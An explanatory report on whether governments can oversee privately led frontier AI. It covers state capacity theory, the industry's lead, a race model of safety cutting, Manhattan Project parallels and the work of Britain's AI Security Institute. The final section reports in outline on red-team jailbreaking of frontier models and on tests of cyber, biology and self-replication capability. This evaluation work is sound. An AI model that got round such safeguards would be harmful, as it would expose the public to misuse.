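# State capacity to govern privately led frontier AI development

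## State capacity and the private lead in frontier AI

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frontier developers decide what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to add (the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from giving harmful help) and when to release it to the public. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) counts these among the most consequential decisions in the field. He adds that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves.

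State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from its legal authority to make them. Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in hospital software. Someone in government has to learn that the model exists, test it or read the company's test results, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and give the company a decision in time to make a difference. Any of these steps can fail even if every law the government needs is in force. Do governments have enough capacity to keep up with private developers?

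### What state capacity is

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who could have anyone near her beheaded, but whose subjects were fairly safe once out of her sight. A modern democracy cannot execute people at will, but it can tax their income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

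Mann therefore called the capitalist democracies despotically weak and infrastructurally strong. He added that these states are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones, a qualification that matters a good deal for AI. He also described the feudal state, which governed through infrastructure that independent magnates, clerics and towns provided by contract and still controlled. A government that can test a model only when the developer agrees to hand it over is closer to that arrangement than to a state collecting taxes through its own tax office.

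Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which Mann quotes, helps explain where infrastructural power comes from. It finds the basis of state power in administrative, policing and military organisations, and in the resources the state extracts from society to run them. Francis Fukuyama's *State-Building* (2004) distinguishes the scope of what a state takes on from its strength in doing it. A parliament can quickly widen the state's scope by passing a law on AI, but building the strength to carry it out takes longer because the state must hire people and buy equipment.

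A state can have legal authority without the capacity to use it. In *Who Can Change Course*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. Tran also gives the example of a public service that runs on a private company's cloud. The state keeps full jurisdiction over the service, but to change supplier it would have to rewrite applications, move large datasets and retrain staff, perhaps while the service is running. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) argue for assessing legal force separately from resources and implementation, because a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it works.

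Political will is distinct from state capacity. Chesterman writes that when United Nations members discussed AI at their 2024 Summit of the Future, there was neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new institution. Only the lack of money is a problem of capacity. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to act, because either way it is seen doing nothing.

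For frontier AI, capacity comes down to six things:

- Information: officials need to know which models exist, including those that a company has not released, what they can do, and how the company tested them.
- Expertise: Prabhakar and colleagues want agencies to have staff who can test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it. Lawyers and auditors count here as well as engineers.
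- Money and computing power: a government with its own large computers can support independent testing directly, while one that relies on imported chips and foreign cloud companies has fewer options. The funding also has to outlast the announcement of the strategy.
- Legal authority: this is the power to demand documents, require tests, and delay or withdraw a model. Having the right to act does not make a government able to act, but without the right it must ask, and can then do only what the company allows.
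- Speed: the finding out and the judging have to end while the decision is still open.
- Coordination between agencies: a model that could help with both hacking and biological weapons concerns security services, health officials and an economics ministry all at once. They need a way to share what they know and to settle who decides.

Technical expertise, access to models and legal powers are poor substitutes for one another. An excellent team cannot test a model it has no access to, and broad legal powers do not help an agency that cannot interpret the test results.

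### How far ahead the companies are

Kim's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* contrasts AI with ARPANET, the US Defense Department network that grew into the internet. The department's research agency set the agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols, and universities built the foundations with public funding. When many private firms entered in the early 1990s, the state still had some influence over the underlying design. By contrast, private firms built the frontier language models with private capital and for commercial ends. Kim concludes that governments have lost both influence over how AI develops and the ability to see where it is going.

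The figures support the first half of that claim. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, to industry and one to universities working alone. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The count covers a hand-picked list of models rather than every model released, but no plausible correction would bring universities close to industry.

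The evidence on visibility is more mixed. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns), the amount of training data or the length of training for several of the largest models, so the public knows least about the models that matter most. But a company may still show a government in confidence what it withholds from the public, and outsiders can estimate the computing power behind a model even when the developer doesn't disclose it. Kim's claim that governments cannot see where AI is heading is about right if it means that officials see only what developers choose to show them, but too strong if it means that they see nothing.

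In the same report's chapter on the economy, Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI at $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, up 127.5% from 2024. Companies in the United States received $285.9 billion of it, those in China $12.4 billion and those in Britain $5.9 billion. The Chinese figure almost certainly understates China's total investment in AI, since it leaves out state-run investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

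Anthropic's accounts illustrate the scale of a company that regulators would have to oversee. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion the quarter before. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million because computing is expensive. It has about 5,300 employees and has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, substantially all of it on computing and infrastructure.

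Governments don't need to match these sums to oversee the companies that spend them, because testing a model costs far less than training one. The gap puts governments at the greatest disadvantage in hiring. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million per employee, and a company with that much revenue can outbid any civil service pay scale for the few people who know how to test a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both public testing bodies, have to recruit the same people.

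### Keeping pace

The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. For example, in the two years to late 2024, the price of running AI of a given ability dropped by a factor of more than 280. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that such a fall shortens the time governments have to write procurement rules and set up oversight. Many more organisations become able to afford capable systems while officials are still drafting rules for the few that could afford them before.

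Governments would find it hard to start sooner, for a reason David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early in its life, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time those effects are clear. Social media is the standard example. Twenty years ago a legislature could easily have set rules for social networks, but with very little idea of which harms to address. Those harms are now familiar, and governments around the world are struggling to deal with them. Acting early can also go wrong. Chesterman gives the example of the American moratorium on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the United States fell behind in the field.

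Frontier AI makes the early half of the dilemma worse because the developers do not know the effects either. As Kim describes it, they scale up a model, observe what emerges and adjust. Officials therefore cannot learn what the next model will do from the company's plans. They have to wait for each new model and test it.

The research group Epoch AI tracks the progress of AI models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in steps before answering). Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. According to Globaia, which charts the index, the scale is set arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores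 are meaningful. A year's progress at the current rate is about seven tenths of the difference between those two models, which came out in June 2024 and August 2025.

For a public agency, the pace of new records in Epoch AI's data is more informative than the scores. From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record, one every seven or eight weeks on average. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. At that rate, two newer record-holders would already be on the market by the end of a four-month review. Some of the thirteen were upgrades of a model already in use, so an agency would not have to start from nothing each time, but many public bodies would struggle even to fill a vacancy in seven or eight weeks.

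They may get shorter, since developers now use AI to build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives figures for its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The gains are uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

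These numbers do not show that research is moving twice as fast. OpenAI itself cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over to AI agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). People still supply most of the ideas. The researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with the company's coding agent.

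The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. Matching that use for one government evaluator would cost about half a million dollars over a working year, on top of salary.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on vast amounts of text and other data, which can take more than 100 days. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse dangerous requests. The company's staff, and sometimes outsiders, test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The company can then release the model by giving customers access through an app or a paid connection for their own software, or by publishing its parameters for anyone to download.

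Anthropic's November 2026 release shows how much the company decides at the last two stages. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the new model before launch. Anthropic then released it in two versions. Paying subscribers get Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, and organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

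Much of a company's internal use of a model comes before the public release, because its developers can use the model as soon as it works, while the public has to wait for testing, safeguards and the launch. In an internal OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026.

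The most hopeful precedent for governments is the regulation of biotechnology in the 1990s. Kim observes that governments set out which genetically modified organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to show that a product was safe, without trying to match the industry or build rival laboratories. This is good evidence that a state can govern companies without equalling their capabilities. But such rules apply when a product reaches the public, and by then a frontier model has already been used to help develop its successor.

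Things can also go wrong before that point. After an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). The company also wants the law to require AI developers to track and publish how far AI is speeding up their own research. This would give governments information about the stage they now see least, though they would still need people who could check it.

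## The Manhattan Project and the difference between governing companies and racing a rival state

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known case of a government leading the development of a dangerous technology. The United States government paid for the project, owned its factories and decided who could work on it. The government had no such authority over the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. Controlling developers at home and racing a rival state are different tasks, and a government that wants AI developed safely may face both.

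### How the state came to own the bomb

Until 1942 the federal government paid only for small studies of uranium. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, it decided to build a bomb and gave the job to the Army Corps of Engineers, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) describes how Groves put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven industrial processes. He ran several side by side because he could not tell which would succeed.

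By the end of 1945 the project had cost $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) finds that about 80% was spent on the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, received 4%. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was more an industrial achievement than a scientific one. Germany never came close to building such plants, although its physicists understood much of the science.

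The project also grew quickly. In late 1942 the bomb existed only on paper, and 22 months later 125,310 people were working on it, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Turnover was so high that contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946.

The chemical company DuPont had the largest job of any of these contractors. It designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government paid DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, took all the patents and covered the company against any loss. DuPont wanted no profit because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War, but it wanted complete control of the plutonium work and got it. When the war ended, DuPont asked to leave, and the Secretary of War could not persuade it to stay. So even in this case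 the state depended on a private company's engineers, though it owned the plant and could look for another operator.

Scarce experts had bargaining power too. Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to serve as army officers, but several scientists Robert Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. The Department of Energy's *Establishing Los Alamos* recounts how Groves gave way and co-signed a letter promising that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Robert Bacher, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined on the understanding that he would resign the day the army took over the laboratory, which it never did.

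The scientists at Los Alamos lived behind barbed wire and armed guards, censors read their mail, and they could not travel more than 100 miles, according to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos*. Elsewhere in the project, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know for their jobs, according to the Nuclear Museum. Congress heard very little about the project. Security officers still handled more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently careless talk, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes these figures from the project's official history.

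The government wanted to own the ideas as well as the factories. According to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, project lawyers recorded about 5,600 inventions and secretly filed some 2,100 patent applications. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to use his rights in the first reactors to gain a say in how Groves ran the project. Groves told him to sign them over or leave, and he signed. The chemist Glenn Seaborg was in a stronger position. His team had done most of its basic work on plutonium before it had a federal contract, so the government did not automatically own the results. Settling the matter took a decade and a payment of $100,000 to each inventor.

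By 1946, then, private owners held very little that Congress would have to take. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough fissionable material (enriched uranium or plutonium) for a bomb. Smaller research facilities could stay private, but the Commission owned whatever fissionable material they made. The Act abolished patents on anything useful only for weapons and provided compensation for the holders. It also criminalized taking part in producing fissionable material abroad, so nobody could escape the law by moving overseas.

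Most of the Commission's property came from another branch of the government. Fehner and Gosling report a bitter debate over the bill, but it was about whether soldiers or civilians should hold the monopoly. There was no atomic industry with investors, customers and lobbyists to oppose the monopoly itself. Congress would probably not have passed the same law if DuPont had built Hanford with its own money and had been selling electricity from it for three years.

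### What is missing in AI

Frontier AI developers are in roughly that position. Private investors paid for their lead, and companies employ the researchers and control the computers. Szilard had to sign or give up work on the bomb, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes a government's terms can stay at a company or move to a competitor. Seaborg's case is the closer parallel because AI developers, like him, did the fundamental work before the state had a contract entitling it to the results.

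Frontier AI models are also commercial products. The government was the only buyer of plutonium, so hospitals and banks didn't have to change their software when it changed its plans. An order to withdraw Anthropic's models would disrupt the work of both the company and its customers, and those customers would complain to their elected representatives.

The comparison is closer for physical infrastructure, since most of the money in both cases goes into huge, visible facilities rather than scientists' salaries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the supply chain for advanced AI chips is easier to control than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters watch has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government that controls the chips has leverage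 over anyone who wants to train a frontier model.

A government has much less control once the model exists. A finished model is a file, so unlike plutonium, it can be stolen by copying, and the owner still has the original. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a state would succeed in stealing the company's models if it made doing so its top priority.

### A mathematical model of the race

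*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which nobody owns all the projects and several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

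The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

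- If nobody knows any capability, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins with s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team simply chooses total safety.

Suppose two teams compete, with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose safety s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%. With full information, the average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%. The table shows the same calculation for five teams and for lower enmity, with μ still at 1.

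| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely throughout the table. But adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

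More surprisingly, in this model it is never worse for teams to be ignorant of each other's progress than to know it, and it is usually better, because a team that knows it has a close competitor has a reason to cut corners on safety. This matters for OpenAI's proposal that developers should publish how much AI is speeding up their research, because publication would inform competitors as well as officials. A confidential report to a regulator would inform only the officials.

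The direction of the effects in the model is useful, but the percentages are not forecasts. The model has one finish line, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and can learn from mistakes that fall short of disaster. It also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another and equally afraid of disaster.

### Adding a government

Armstrong and colleagues do not include governments in their model, so the calculation below extends it and is not one of their results. It uses the same rules and starts from the example with two teams, enmity 1 and no knowledge of capabilities.

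Suppose one government has authority over both teams and enforces a minimum safety level of 0.9. Each team would like to go lower, so both settle at 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. With five teams, it falls from 80% to 10%. Each team still wins as often as before, because all of them have slowed by the same amount. With two teams, the chance that a given team builds a successful AI rises from 25% to 45%. A company can therefore have good reason to ask for a rule it would not follow alone, as OpenAI's chief scientist did in September.

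All this depends on the state's capacity to measure safety. If the statute requires 0.9 but inspectors cannot tell 0.9 from 0.7, both teams will settle at 0.7 and the risk will be 30%.

Now suppose the second team belongs to a foreign government that nobody can compel, so only the home team has to keep to a safety level of 0.9. If the rival can see this, its best choice is a safety level of about 0.75. The home team is now easier to beat, so the rival can be more careful. The rival wins 64% of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is about 20%. That is twice the risk when both teams are under one law, but well below the original 50%.

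If the rival does not know about the home team's restraint, or does not believe in it, the outcome is worse. The rival stays at 0.5 and wins 82% of the time, and the risk is 43%. The home team's chance of building a successful AI falls to 16%, instead of rising to 33% as it would if the rival saw and believed the rule.

One-sided restraint makes the home team win less often, so the common worry that it lets the rival win is partly right. But restraint can still be worthwhile if the rival can verify it and also fears a disaster. To get the rest of the way to 10%, the home government has to change the rival's choice through a bargain or a threat.

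### Two sets of tools

A government has legal power over its own companies. It can require tests, fine a company that skips them, subpoena documents, tax computing, or write safety conditions into its purchasing contracts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 authorised the Atomic Energy Commission to demand records and required it to frequently inspect any research that produced fissionable material, all without the consent of the people inspected.

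A treaty needs the consent of the states it binds. In June 1946, seven weeks before President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. The Soviet Union refused. According to Fehner and Gosling, it wanted its own bomb and would not give up its veto over the authority's actions. That summer, the United States government gained complete control at home but none abroad, although the technology, the officials and the urgency were the same.

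Export controls fall between governing companies and racing a rival state, because they bind domestic companies in order to hold back a foreign one. Chesterman treats the American controls on advanced chips as proof that Washington can still limit who develops frontier systems. He also notes that such power lapses easily. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the parameters of certain advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

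The difference in information may matter even more. A government can question a company's employees under oath, but to learn about a rival state it has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and guesses that can be badly wrong. When Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to urge support for uranium research, he warned that German physicists were working on it too. The United States raced to build a bomb before Germany, which turned out to be nowhere near having one.

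Companies have their own ways of escaping control. They can move or threaten to move, and Chesterman expects them to look for permissive jurisdictions. This threat is weaker for frontier developers because a data centre is hard to move and its chips need export licences. Lobbying costs less than moving, and Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal.

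Of the ways a company can escape regulation, the state's dependence on it is the hardest to block. A ministry that relies on a company's models will hesitate to punish that company, much as the War Department could only plead with DuPont. A rival state can also lobby and make others depend on it, but it mostly doesn't need to escape, because it was never subject to the law. It can refuse to sign an agreement, or sign one and then violate it.

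### Why the two tasks get tangled

In practice the same officials deal with both problems, and their fear of a foreign rival affects what they are willing to ask of companies at home. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, written under the Biden administration, Schneider and Mittelsteadt argue that requiring licences for AI would slow its adoption and probably cede market share to Chinese competitors. Their evidence is weak, since the government report they cite on the effects of licensing is about permits to practise an occupation, and those effects have little bearing on whether somebody should test a few frontier models a year.

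Schneider and Mittelsteadt describe how Chinese regulators drafted strict rules for generative AI in 2023, then loosened them after companies and academics complained. They take this as a reason for American regulators to go easy as well. If officials in Beijing reason the same way about Washington, each government will use the other's leniency to justify its own, and both will end up with weaker rules than either would choose alone. This is the same dynamic as in the race model, with governments in place of teams and regulation in place of safety.

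A second difficulty is that no state governs all the developers. American law cannot set the safety level of a Chinese company such as Alibaba. But the United States comes close to governing all the leaders. Its laws apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies that have set records in Epoch AI's index, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

The United States has legal authority over the leading AI companies but worries about the consequences of using it, so its problem is mainly one of will. Britain and the European Union could be entirely willing to govern frontier AI and still have little authority in the United States, where most frontier training happens. The American position also lasts only as long as the American lead, and Schneider and Mittelsteadt think that theft, the movement of researchers and openly shared models will erode that lead.

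### Building the technology jointly

One response to rivalry is to reduce the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Chesterman lists CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund together, among the popular models for an international AI body.

Belfield proposes a more detailed plan for a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would start with a pilot project, increase investment if the pilot went well, bring in the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects a joint project to be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one led by a technology company or a single state. Members would join to get access to advanced chips.

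To catch up, such a project would need computing power, money and staff. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would take tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. The investment would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's spending commitments alone are roughly twenty times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. A public project would also have to hire from the companies it was trying to overtake. It would have to move fast, too, because the Manhattan Project took 22 months to reach its full size, and at the recent pace a dozen new models would take the lead in turn in that time.

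A government starting from nothing is unlikely to win that race. Short of nationalising the companies, its realistic option is to follow Belfield's later stages, where the public project absorbs the existing developers. Groves did much the same when he hired DuPont, but he could offer a wartime cause and an indemnity, and DuPont had no atomic business to give up. A modern government would be asking companies to give up their main business, and its best leverage is control of the chips. Belfield concedes that the case weakens if better algorithms start to matter more than computing power, since small teams could then do without the partnership's chips.

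A partnership that left China out could also make the remaining race more hostile. In the race model, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and full knowledge of one another have a 67% chance of disaster. If they merge into two blocs and enmity rises to 1, the chance is still 67%. If enmity stays at 0.5, it falls to 42%. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until last, but on these numbers most of the benefit of merging depends on such agreements.

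## Britain's AI Security Institute

Since 2023 Britain has employed scientists and engineers to test the AI models that companies build, which is cheaper than owning frontier AI or building its own. Their organisation, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is the best-funded public body of its kind in the world. It has no power to approve or ban a model, and the law does not require developers to share their models with it. Its record is therefore good evidence of how much a government with little legal authority can achieve through expertise.

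### Origin, staff and pay

On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in start-up funding. Sunak later told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the pace of development surprised even the three executives. In November he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

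The institute changed its name in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its staff would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. AISI has still kept some wider research, including randomised trials of emotional dependence on chatbots.

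The institute has about 100 employees, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call the job a tour of duty. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by 2026 the New York Times expected a valuation of $900 billion.

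*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) rightly counts this recruitment among AISI's main successes. Britain has hired a hundred people even though it could not outbid other employers for them. It is less clear that a sense of duty would attract a thousand, and people who join for a tour of duty eventually leave.

### The budget

Published figures for AISI's funding measure different things. Mint puts the annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025. At £66 million a year, that sum would last more than three and a half years, so it is almost certainly a multi-year settlement. The New York Times gives a total of £360 million. If that includes the £240 million, the remaining £120 million would cover the earlier years, beginning with the taskforce's £100 million.

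In October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This must be on top of the £360 million, because the New York Times published that total before Keir Starmer left office in July. Commitments since 2023 therefore come to about £480 million. If the new money lasts three years, it will raise the annual budget to a little over £100 million.

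10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions a larger sum, £500 million in the October Budget, but that money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The same statement gives £200 million for the last Spending Review, which is hard to reconcile with £240 million for AISI alone unless the two figures cover different years.

AISI's annual budget of £66 million (about $88 million) is large for a public testing body. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the budget is very small by the companies' standards. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to $184 million a day, more than twice what AISI receives in a year.

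A shortage of funds does not explain the institute's pay ceiling. If all 100 employees earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. Britain could pay its evaluators more if it were willing to pay some civil servants far more than others.

Computing does not seem to be the main constraint either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65 in early 2026. But testers who save money by cutting a model's working time will underrate it, since models solve harder tasks when they can work for longer. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes experiments that confirm this, and a tool that runs each test only until the result is precise enough.

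### How a test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who often give it access before release. In its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The public often cannot tell who has agreed to what, so a company that quietly declines risks little harm to its reputation. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

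The researchers then measure what the model can do. For this they remove many of the restrictions found in the public version, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. A model that refuses to attack a computer may still know how to, and an attacker who got past the refusal would find out. The tasks take several forms:

- Question sets: AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, and compares the model's answers with those of people who hold doctorates in the field.
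- Long written tasks: the model writes a laboratory procedure, which other AI models mark out of ten. A score below five means that an essential component is missing. AISI has checked some of the procedures in a real laboratory.
- Agent tasks: the model works by itself towards a goal, for example breaking into a network of computers that AISI has built for the purpose.
- Studies with people: novices attempt a task with or without the model's help.

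A separate team tests the safeguards by posing as attackers and looking for jailbreaks. It is most interested in universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. The team records how long a skilled attacker needs and how reliably the model then complies. When OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of it.

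AISI then tells the developer what it found. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says the companies try to fix each problem and report back. According to another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the findings lead to tangible changes in models before release. This is plausible, since companies have good reason to accept free expert help. But outsiders can't easily check the claim, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

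### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute gathered two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers models released up to October 2025 and gives trends rather than scores for named companies.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | about 50% |
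| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Success on simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

In 2025, a model for the first time completed an expert-level cyber task that usually requires more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete in half of attempts was doubling roughly every eight months. In biology, people with doctorates scored 38% on AISI's questions, and the best model did about 60% better. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

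The results on safeguards are mixed. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. This took ten minutes for one model, using a known weakness, and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which required a new method. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the comparison covers only two systems and one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend better than almost any other. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent models.

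It also found that more capable models are hardly any harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. The effort a company puts into its defences matters much more. This is encouraging for a body like AISI, because a company can increase its effort after learning that its defences are weak.

The figures are not forecasts and do not measure real-world harm. They may also understate what models can do. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Attackers can make such improvements too, and have more time to do so.

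The department promised that the report would become a regular publication. No second edition had appeared by 25 November 2026, although AISI had published dozens of shorter pieces. In February, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete from eight months to 4.7, and by May two models had substantially exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. An annual report on cyber abilities would be badly out of date for most of the year, so the shorter pieces are probably a better use of a small staff.

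### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

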